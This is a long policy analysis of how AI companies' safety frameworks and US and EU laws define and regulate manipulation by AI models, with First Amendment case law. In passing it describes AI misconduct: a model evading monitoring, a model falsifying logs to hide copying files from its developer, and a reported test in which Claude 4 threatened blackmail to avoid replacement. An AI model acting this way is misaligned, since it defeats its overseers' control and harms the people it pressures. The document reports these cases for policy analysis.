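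OpenAI divides three of the four risks into tiers. A model at the lowest cyberattack tier may help about as much as public resources do, while one at the highest can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The weapons tiers run from a model that gives experts minor help to one that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The loss-of-control tiers run from a model that deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests to one that can evade monitoring without being reliably detected.

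The section on harmful manipulation is one short paragraph. In it, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although the paragraph does not include a tier.

The word "exploratory" doesn't explain why OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation. OpenAI also applies the word to most of its loss-of-control tiers, yet it wrote three of them, and Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold that it calls exploratory. OpenAI could also have adapted the four-level persuasion scale from its 2023 framework. That scale had serious flaws, but its existence would weaken any argument from OpenAI that the field is too new for a threshold.

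### A narrower definition

OpenAI took its descriptions of cyberattack and weapons from the Code almost word for word. It rewrote the one for manipulation.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the manipulator distorts | Behaviour or beliefs | Behaviour, with public opinion among the examples |
| Targets | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None named; the examples concern the public |
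| Means | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting | Influence operations, election interference, other coordinated campaigns |
| Special concerns | Conversations of several turns, and influence people cannot detect | None |
| What it could damage | Democratic processes and fundamental rights | Democratic processes |

OpenAI's examples follow the word "including", so the definition does not strictly rule anything out, but they still point its staff toward campaigns to influence public opinion. The definition would clearly cover a government that tuned a chatbot to slant its answers before an election. A lobbyist who used a cloned voice to deceive a minister's adviser would fit badly, because the deception is not part of a campaign and does not target the public. A companion app that plays on the guilt of several million users has no obvious place either, since its maker wants subscriptions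 and has no interest in public opinion.

OpenAI's most serious omission is decision-makers, because the manipulation of such people was the Code's strongest reason for treating manipulation as a risk of sudden and irreversible harm. Without them, manipulation looks like the slow, diffuse problem that OpenAI described when it removed persuasion in 2025. OpenAI's wording also returns to election interference and coordinated campaigns, which makes it closer to the Code's December 2024 draft than to the text OpenAI signed.

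### Monitoring instead of testing

OpenAI writes that many of the risks from harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations", and not by testing the model before release. A reasonable argument for this is that influence operations depend on fake accounts, money and distribution. The same paragraph about immigration may be harmless in a student's essay but harmful when a thousand fake accounts post it. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these cases, but patterns across accounts might.

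The argument for monitoring works because OpenAI defines manipulation as coordinated campaigns, for which monitoring is the natural response. The Code also covers manipulation within a conversation, such as a model tailoring its case to one person over many exchanges without that person noticing its purpose. Researchers can test for this before release, as Google DeepMind did with more than 10,000 people. OpenAI claims only that "many" of the risks suit monitoring, and it does not say what it will do about the others.

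Monitoring also leaves OpenAI as almost the only party able to see manipulation. xAI (2025) observed in its framework that people mostly use AI in private, so reports from outsiders are less useful than on social media, where anyone can see and flag an abusive post. A voter who has had a manipulative conversation may not know there is anything to report.

OpenAI also handles manipulation through rules for its customers. Its help page *EU AI Act* tells them not to use its services for the manipulative techniques that Article 5 forbids. The page's summary is slightly stricter than the Act because it omits the requirement that the harm be significant. But rules for customers cannot address a model that manipulates people without instructions from anyone.

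### Does this satisfy the Code?

The Code requires a signatory to identify harmful manipulation as a risk, analyse it, and decide whether it is acceptable by comparing it with measurable tiers. OpenAI has identified the risk, but the difficulty is in analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable.

The case against OpenAI comes mostly from its own text. OpenAI writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The Code requires these estimates for all four risks. OpenAI also says it reviews the tiers for each risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but it cannot do this for manipulation, which has no tiers. The Code allows companies to use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four.

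In OpenAI's defense, the Code lets companies publish a summary of their framework, and the full version that the AI Office receives could contain more. OpenAI also promises a yearly review and a plan to fix anything that falls short of the Code. Finally, the Code asks for state-of-the-art methods, so a company could argue that it can't fall behind when such methods barely exist.

The last argument was stronger in 2025. By May 2026, Google DeepMind had reported testing Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation and had a written threshold to compare the results with. The point about the summary is better, but companies normally shorten a public version to protect security or trade secrets, and OpenAI gave neither reason, saying instead that its method was unfinished. Judging by the public text, OpenAI has named the risk without meeting the duties that follow from naming it. The decision belongs to the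 AI Office, which can see the full document.

Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* reports that when the Code came out, the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, complained that it gave companies "unilateral discretion" over matters like thresholds for unacceptable risk. Companies could use that discretion to set generous thresholds, but OpenAI's entry raises the simpler problem that a company might set none at all.

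### Anthropic

Anthropic also keeps two documents, and the difference between them is clearer. The voluntary one is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. On its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic lists what the policy's thresholds cover: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key areas such as AI development. Manipulation is not on the list, and none of the policy changes Anthropic lists, up to version 3.3 in May 2026, concerns it.

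The other document is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the EU Code (PPC Land, 2025), and it published the framework that December, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The December announcement said the framework covered cyberattack, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page also listed harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have widened the framework in between, or it may have left manipulation out of the announcement because that concerned a Californian law that does not require it. Either way, manipulation entered Anthropic's description of its duties through regulation.

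Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against its risk categories, but its description does not list the tiers. If the system covers manipulation, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI.

Anthropic has also tested for something close to OpenAI's definition. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether the model could run influence campaigns in two scenarios, scored by how many of 70 success criteria it met. The fully trained version refused from the start and completed almost nothing. Anthropic concluded, with support from outside evaluators, that the model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed a person to direct most of the steps. It could not by itself effectively manage networks of fake personas, coordinate content delivery or carry out social engineering at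 scale.

The finding about capability must have come mainly from a version of the model without refusal training, which is the right version to test if the question is what a determined attacker could get out of it. The refusals are less reassuring than they look, because a covert operator would be unlikely to ask for a whole campaign at once and could ask for one plausible post after another.

Anthropic tested whether a model could run an influence operation, so the result provides little evidence about whether the posts would have changed anyone's mind. Still, the test weakens OpenAI's claim that monitoring suits influence operations better than testing does, because it showed which parts of the work still needed a human. A company could use that result to define a tier, for example by setting the limit at a model that can manage the personas and the delivery without help.

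In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would let governments block dangerous AI deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four catastrophic risks Anthropic named: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic was by then assessing manipulation to comply with EU rules, but it did not ask for a law that would cover manipulation.

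### xAI

xAI uses a single framework and has rewritten it to suit different laws. The version of 30 December 2025 states that it complies with SB 53. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and manipulation is not a risk in its own right. Deception and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user, appear only as traits that could make loss of control worse.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has four risk domains, which xAI (2026) says it took from the EU Code. Harmful manipulation is now one of them. xAI defines it as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Like Google DeepMind's threshold, this definition excludes models that manipulate people unprompted. Unlike the weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control domains, manipulation has no section on how xAI addresses it. It also has no tier or named test.

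The longer list has fewer firm limits. In December, xAI said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The MASK limit was lenient, but an outsider could have checked it. In the June sections on weapons and loss of control, xAI refers only to unnamed benchmarks.

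Two sentences in xAI's June text, on how the company decides whether to accept a risk, are identical to sentences OpenAI had published a month earlier. xAI may have copied them, or both companies may have used a common template. One of the sentences is about reviewing the tiers for each category, which means even less in xAI's text because its sections on the other three risks contain no tiers either.

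This matters more for xAI than for most companies because its model, Grok, replies to people publicly on the social network X. xAI presents this as a safety advantage, since the public can see what Grok says and complain. Replying publicly also gives Grok a very large audience, which is one of the conditions the Code addresses.

### A template with the tier left blank

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for an imaginary developer, though it could easily be mistaken for a real company's framework. METR based it mainly on the Code. The file shows the 13 August 2025 version beside the 18 November version, which also draws on SB 53. In *Published company policies*, METR describes its example frameworks as illustrative and says they are not recommendations.

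In the November version, METR defines fairly precise tiers for the other risks. One cyberattack tier covers models that succeed half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The weapons tier covers models that significantly help non-experts cause more than 100 deaths. In both versions, METR quotes the Code's definition of manipulation, notes that "a measurable risk tier should be defined", and leaves the tier blank.

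This gives OpenAI some support, since METR did not propose a tier even though it had no product to protect. But METR specialises in what models can do autonomously, so the omission may reflect its expertise more than the difficulty of defining a tier. METR did write safeguards for manipulation. For instance, it says developers should avoid training a model to secretly influence users' opinions and should work with social media platforms that build on the model. The November version adds monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. These are mostly system-level mitigations of the kind OpenAI prefers, but METR lists them as requirements that would accompany a tier.

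### What companies list when no law asks them to

Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, so they must assess manipulation risk for the EU just as OpenAI must, whatever their voluntary policies include. Meta, which did not sign, can more easily argue that its models pose no such risk.

| Developer | In its own safety policy? | In a document written for regulators? | Threshold for manipulation | Testing |
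|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, since April 2025 | Yes, since May 2026 | None | Prefers monitoring after release |
| Anthropic | No | Yes, by July 2026 | Says its framework has tiers, without describing them here | Influence-campaign test on Mythos Preview |
| xAI | One document serves both purposes | Not in December 2025; yes in June 2026 | None | None named |
| Google DeepMind | One document serves both purposes | Yes, since September 2025 | One, labelled exploratory | Trials with human participants |

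As late as November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company risk lists, showed manipulation in Google DeepMind's categories but not in OpenAI's. As the EU's enforcement date approached, xAI added manipulation, which it had left out of its framework for California, to a new version written for both California and the EU. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same company wrote the same kind of document twice in six months. According to METR, the EU had expected signatories to comply since August 2025, so xAI's public framework went most of a year without a risk the company had agreed to assess.

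The Code has therefore changed what companies list much more than what they measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern across all risks. Five companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines neared, but some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic show concern about manipulation. Anthropic studies election integrity outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI investigates influence operations and bans political campaigning. But their voluntary policies show that neither company currently thinks manipulation should be able to stop a release in the way that a biological weapons result can. Anthropic says that its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law, so its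 omission of manipulation is deliberate.

Keeping two documents helps regulators. If the Commission's contractors produce a workable threshold for manipulation, OpenAI can add it to the *Frontier Governance Framework* without first deciding that it was wrong to drop persuasion. But OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to that document, and they have little reason to go beyond what the AI Office requires.

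## California's SB 53: a catastrophic risk definition without manipulation

SB 53 mentions neither manipulation nor persuasion, but it covers two narrow kinds of manipulation under other names. One is very large fraud by a model that nobody is supervising, and the other is a model deceiving the company that built it.

### The definition

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to great harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

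1. Giving "expert-level assistance" to people who want to make or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "including theft by false pretense".
3. "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

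A danger that fits none of the three entries on the list is not a catastrophic risk under the law, however many people it harms.

The first entry covers a model that helps a person build a weapon, but the second applies only if no person is meaningfully in charge. The definition therefore covers a terrorist who follows a chatbot's instructions for building a weapon, but not a gang that closely directs a chatbot's frauds. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers only misuse by people, so the gang's frauds could count toward it. A model that began defrauding people unprompted could count only under California's definition.

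The definition excludes risk from information that a model gives out if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, other than from another foundation model. This exclusion makes sense for facts about pathogens but less for persuasion, because a propagandist's talking points may all be public while the danger lies in a conversation that fits them to each listener. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful influence operation, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

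The last exclusion affects manipulation most directly. Property under SB 53 includes intangible property, such as money in a bank account, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as property loss. A model that spread a false rumour and cut a company's market value by $20 billion would have caused no property loss under the law.

### A fraud that qualifies

In theft by false pretense, the owner hands over property because she believes the thief's lie. This fits the view of manipulation as trickery, but not as pressure. A model that makes lonely people feel guilty until they send money, without lying, has not committed theft. If it threatens them, it may have committed extortion, which El-Sayed and colleagues would probably class as coercion.

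Suppose a company gives a model control of email and telephone accounts, tells it to raise money, and stops checking what it does. The model clones the voice of a bank's chief executive and persuades the bank's staff to release a $1.2 billion payment. The model acts without human supervision, and a human who did the same would be guilty of theft. The loss exceeds $1 billion and comes from one payment, so it also meets the single-incident condition.

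The remaining condition is that the risk was foreseeable and material. A developer that had already seen its model lie to get money in tests would struggle to deny that the risk was foreseeable. OpenAI, for example, ran a test in which one model tried to trick another into giving it imaginary money.

If the model instead took $4,000 from each of 300,000 people over six months, the total would still be $1.2 billion and the crime would be the same, but it would be hard to call the thefts a single incident. An earlier draft would have covered them because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July 2025, the bill applied to harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text keeps only "single incident", so the law covers the one large fraud but probably misses the many small thefts, which look more like how scammers work.

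If a large developer breaks the rules on a qualifying risk, for example by ignoring its own published framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest such developer and far less for the largest.

### An election campaign that cannot

If the party consultants described earlier used a chatbot to talk to several hundred thousand undecided voters and changed the election result, their campaign would injure nobody, destroy no property and not be a single incident. If markets fell on the news, the lost share value wouldn't count as property damage, and the consultants would be in charge throughout.

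The campaign would still fall outside the second entry even if the model ran it with no supervision and the new government's first decision caused a thousand deaths in a day, because misleading a voter is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

The third entry does not require a crime, so it might cover deaths caused by manipulation in one unlikely case. If a model escaped its developer's control and spread false reports of ballot fraud, and a riot then killed more than 50 people, the deaths might count. They would count because the model had escaped, so deaths caused by the same false reports would not count if the model were under its user's control.

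Leaving manipulation out of the definition also narrows SB 53's other provisions. The law forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that would not stop a company from publicly understating its model's power to sway voters. It also protects safety employees who report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. An employee worried about election manipulation would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

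It is less clear whether the Attorney General can enforce the manipulation sections that some companies include in their frameworks anyway, as Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI now do. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but it defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. A company accused of ignoring its own manipulation threshold could make a good argument that this part of its document is not legally part of the framework.

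### When a model deceives its developer

SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve harm: a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights that kills or injures someone. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" on its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured.

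For example, a model working inside a company might falsify its activity logs so that the monitoring software missed it copying files. Even if the company stopped the model at once, it would have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services if the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July draft did not include that condition, so any real deception aimed at defeating controls would have been reportable. Under the final wording, the company judges whether the increase in risk was material, and may reasonably decide that one falsified log did not increase the risk enough.

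A model's deception triggers a report under this heading only if it deceives the developer, so misleading users or a customer's security staff does not count. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes a test in which researchers told Claude 4 that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace it, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. This would not be reportable because the researchers had staged the situation.

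This exception keeps companies from being punished for looking hard for bad behaviour. It also means that a developer whose model repeatedly deceived people in tests could have no incident to report, although it would still have to summarise the results of its risk assessments when it released the model.

The public will learn little about individual cases, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year. Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law therefore addresses models that deceive their developers, which is a different threat from models that manipulate the public.

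### Where the list came from

Manipulation was missing from the vetoed 2024 bill and from both the July and final versions of SB 53. California legislators therefore did not remove it from the definition, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

The vetoed bill was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It was much stricter than SB 53 and would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The table compares its definition with the two later ones.

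| | SB 1047, passed August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Financial loss | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding lost share value |
| Must it be one event? | No | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
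| Crimes by the model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Human role in those crimes | Limited oversight | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight |
| Other harms | "Grave harms" of comparable severity | None | None |

SB 1047 came closest to covering manipulation, through its last row. A prosecutor could have argued that a stolen election was a grave harm to public safety and security, but would have had to show that it was as severe as mass casualties or a $500 million loss. Companies had good reason to dislike such an open-ended category in a bill that could block a release. SB 53 blocks no releases, so a broader list would have burdened them much less, but the Legislature gave it a narrower list than SB 1047's.

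The core of the list is older than either bill. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted in 2024 that SB 1047 drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These examples are close to SB 53's list without the crimes, and deception appears only as a way for a model to escape oversight.

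Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He did not criticise the bill's list of harms in the long extract of the message that the Assembly committee reprinted.

#### What the experts said

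Newsom asked three academics to lead a group that would advise on a better approach. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill and said they were not covering all the ways people can misuse AI. According to a summary of their work, *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, though, the malicious uses they describe include "manipulation of public opinion via disinformation".

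Wiener took a shorter list from them. In his statement to the Assembly committee in July, he quoted the group on the growing evidence for severe harm from "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The Legislature repeated the three dangers almost word for word in the findings at the start of SB 53. This is the best-documented reason for the list's shape, but it explains only what the list includes. Bommasani and colleagues offered the three as examples of severe harm, and the Legislature turned them into something close to the whole definition.

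#### What the committee said

In September, the committee's analysts listed persuasion first in their survey of the risks of frontier models, ahead of cyberattacks and biological weapons. They cited deepfakes intended to influence elections, studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, and a secret experiment in which bots posing as real people tried to change Reddit users' minds. They wrote that manipulation of this kind at scale "could undermine democratic institutions". They also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who worries that people's beliefs may come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most.

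A few pages later, the same analysts explained the definition of catastrophic risk without mentioning persuasion. They relied on the expert group's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. They argued that each type of conduct on the list "would have required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed.

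That explanation works for pathogens and cyberattacks, but not for the rest of the list. Theft, including theft by false pretense, has never required expert knowledge, and neither have extortion and assault. The analysts' better point was that a model can now do these things with little or no human prompting. But a model can also persuade voters with little prompting, and the analysts wrote that frontier models may "deceive users" in ways that earlier technology could not. Applied consistently, their reasoning would have either added autonomous manipulation of the public to the list or removed theft from it.

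The difference may be that stolen money is easy to count. The definition is based on deaths and financial losses, and manipulating opinion does not directly cause either. This is an inference, and the committee did not give it as a reason.

#### What lobbyists asked for

The committee reported that by September Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share value. But the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition.

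None of this shows that industry lobbied to keep manipulation out of the bill, and it had little need to, because the bill never included it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In the part of their letter that the committee printed, they objected to the exemption of smaller developers and to the rules on trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but not to the list of risks. Anthropic wrote in support and was content with a definition limited to mass casualties and large financial losses.

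The committee printed only the names of the other supporters, which included Mothers Against Media Addiction and Common Sense Media. These two groups might be expected to care more about manipulative chatbots than about pathogens. Some supporters may have asked for a broader definition, but the committee recorded no such request. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

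Concern about free speech is another possible reason for the omission. A California law about persuasive speech, unlike one about nerve agents, would invite a First Amendment challenge, and Wiener had already lost one bill. That concern would have been reasonable, but the committee did not mention it when explaining the definition. The simplest account is that each drafter started from the previous list and nobody with influence over the bill pushed to add manipulation.

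### Illinois and New York

Other states have also legislated. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois policymakers were considering a bill on safety protocols for the most severe AI risks. Illinois's governor signed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how California's omission can spread. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the Act had its own definition of "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul signed on the condition that legislators would amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance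 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments addressed this by aligning the Act with SB 53. She signed them on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way. New York therefore also leaves out manipulation and uses California's thresholds for fraud. Hochul's stated reason for the change was to make duties clearer, so it doesn't show that New York weighed the danger of manipulation and dismissed it.

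New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the Act. The department may be able to clarify what counts as a single incident, which would determine whether 300,000 small frauds qualify. It probably could not add election manipulation, because a regulator ordinarily cannot add to a closed list written by legislators.

A federal law could override both states' laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. But Congress had passed no such law when Hochul signed the amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

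California has no regular procedure for revisiting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this review does not cover catastrophic risk. If evidence emerged that models could manipulate people on a dangerous scale, the department would have no duty to raise it, and adding manipulation to the definition would require a new bill.

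## Free speech and the US state laws that do name manipulation

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may explain why SB 53 leaves out manipulation. It prevents governments from restricting or compelling speech without a strong reason, and attempts to persuade voters are among the most protected kinds of speech. But states have regulated some AI manipulation. Texas bans AI systems that deliberately encourage people to hurt themselves, and California will soon limit what companion chatbots may tell children. The First Amendment binds only governments, so it cannot have forced OpenAI to drop persuasion from its own framework.

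### What a state may restrict

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on loud political speeches is content-based, while a general limit on noise at night is not. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and apply "strict scrutiny" to them, so the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Few laws survive this test. Courts are even more hostile to viewpoint discrimination, where a law favours one side of a debate.

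Similar rules apply when a state makes someone speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that the Constitution makes no significant distinction between compelled speech and compelled silence. Courts give states more room to regulate commercial speech, which is roughly speech that proposes a sale. Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, a state needs only a reasonable justification to require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that courts have upheld some requirements to disclose terms of service, though they still consider the burden on speech.

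Even deliberate lies are usually protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. States can restrict a few old and narrow categories of speech much more freely. Fraud requires that the victim relied on a lie and lost something by it, and defamation requires damage to someone's reputation. Incitement is speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Manipulation is not one of these categories, and legislatures cannot add it just because they think it does more harm than good. Theft by false pretense, the only way of manipulating the public that SB 53 clearly covers, is a form of fraud.

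### Election deepfakes

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced the video, and in September he signed two laws against deceptive election media. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers' account of the case, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

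One of the laws, California's AB 2839, banned realistic fakes of candidates doing or saying things they had not, if the fakes were likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that deepfakes can influence how people vote, citing robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to go to the polls. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate and not those that helped one. He also found that California had failed to show that narrower measures, such as defamation law and fact-checking, would not work.

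California also argued that lies meant to "manipulate voters to change their voting behavior" cause a legally recognised harm, much as fraud does. Mendez rejected this because fraud requires reliance and an actual injury, not just an intent to deceive and manipulate. European consumer law requires only an impaired decision, but an American state that wants to protect voters has to identify some further harm.

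Mendez suggested that a narrower law could cover false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. On this reasoning, a state could probably stop the slanted chatbot from giving voters the wrong election date, but not from misrepresenting a party's tax policy.

He also found the law too vague. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether Kohls's video was illegal. A fake that shows a candidate endorsing open borders may repel some voters and please her supporters, so nobody can reliably predict whether it will hurt her chances. A risk tier based on damage to an election would have the same problem.

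The injunction protects only the plaintiffs, so AB 2839 formally still applies to everyone else, although anyone the state pursued would cite the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez had struck down the companion law, AB 2655, three weeks earlier. That law would have required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates. The ruling rested on Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the case was still pending in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). Section 230 would probably protect a chatbot's maker less, because the chatbot writes its own answers.

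Montana's law has the same flaw as California's. It requires disclosures on AI-generated political media in the 60 days before voting begins, and defines a deepfake partly by an intent to injure a candidate's reputation. A conservative political committee had mailed altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters blocked the state from enforcing the law against the committee while its case continues. According to *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026), a commentary in the conservative outlet PJ Media that quotes the ruling, she found that the law probably discriminates by viewpoint because it treats equally deceptive media differently depending on whether it hurts or helps a candidate.

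More than 30 states have passed laws on political deepfakes, and some are more narrowly written. Arizona requires a label on deceptive deepfakes of candidates only in the 90 days before an election, exempts satire, and sets fines that start at $10 a day. The National Law Review article recommends this approach. Arizona's law is probably safer from a free speech challenge than California's, but it covers only fakes of real candidates, so it would not affect a chatbot that openly argues with a voter and impersonates nobody.

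### Reports that reveal an opinion

The cases on compelled reports are a closer comparison for a duty to assess persuasion risk, because such a duty would not ban any speech. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what action they had taken. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law in court.

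The trial judge sided with California in December 2023, applying the *Zauderer* test because companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in September 2024. Smith reasoned that a company cannot define disinformation without taking a position on intensely disputed questions, such as whether posts alleging election fraud count. He concluded that the reports were not commercial speech and that calling the law a transparency measure did not exempt it from strict scrutiny. He did not decide whether the state could require companies to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. PJ Media's *Court Just Spanked Gavin Newsom Over the First Amendment* (March 2025) said the reporting requirements were gone for good, although its account of the procedure is imprecise.

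A month before it ruled for X, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that is an even closer comparison, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. AEI, a conservative think tank, says the decision stopped the state from making platforms write reports on the risk of exposing children to "harmful" but lawful speech. Persuasion is also lawful speech that might be harmful, and a state that required companies to assess its risks would be asking for much the same kind of report.

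But a federal judge in Manhattan reached the opposite result in August 2026, on a New York law similar to California's. The law requires large social media companies to disclose how they deal with hate. X argued that this forced it to reveal sensitive and controversial speech. Judge John Cronan disagreed and compared the reports to calorie counts, which are factual even though Burger King chooses to sell food with more calories than Sweetgreen's salads (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*). The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decision stands.

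Cronan's comparison works better for measurements of persuasion than for judgements about whether it is manipulative. If a company's trial finds that its model moved people's opinions by eight points on a 100-point scale, that is a fact about a product. Whether that shift amounts to harmful manipulation is a judgement, and in politics a controversial one. A state would have a much better case for requiring companies to report only the number than for requiring the judgement.

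A company that asks a court to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds must also show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back two cases on Texas and Florida laws limiting how platforms moderate posts because the lower courts had not made this comparison. X met the standard in its challenge to AB 587 because the law raised the same problem for every company it covered. A persuasion law that covered fraud, companionship apps and politics together would be harder to strike down as a whole, but a company could still challenge the part on politics.

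States get little extra room to regulate persuasion when the persuader has power over the listener. California forbade employers to punish workers who refuse to attend meetings about the employer's political or religious views, including its views on unions. Such meetings might count as undue influence under European consumer law. But the Ninth Circuit kept the ban on hold in 2026, as the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* reports. The court held that strict scrutiny applies because whether the law covers a meeting depends on what the employer talks about.

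### Is a chatbot's output speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. If it doesn't, a state could regulate a model's arguments much as it regulates the brakes on a car.

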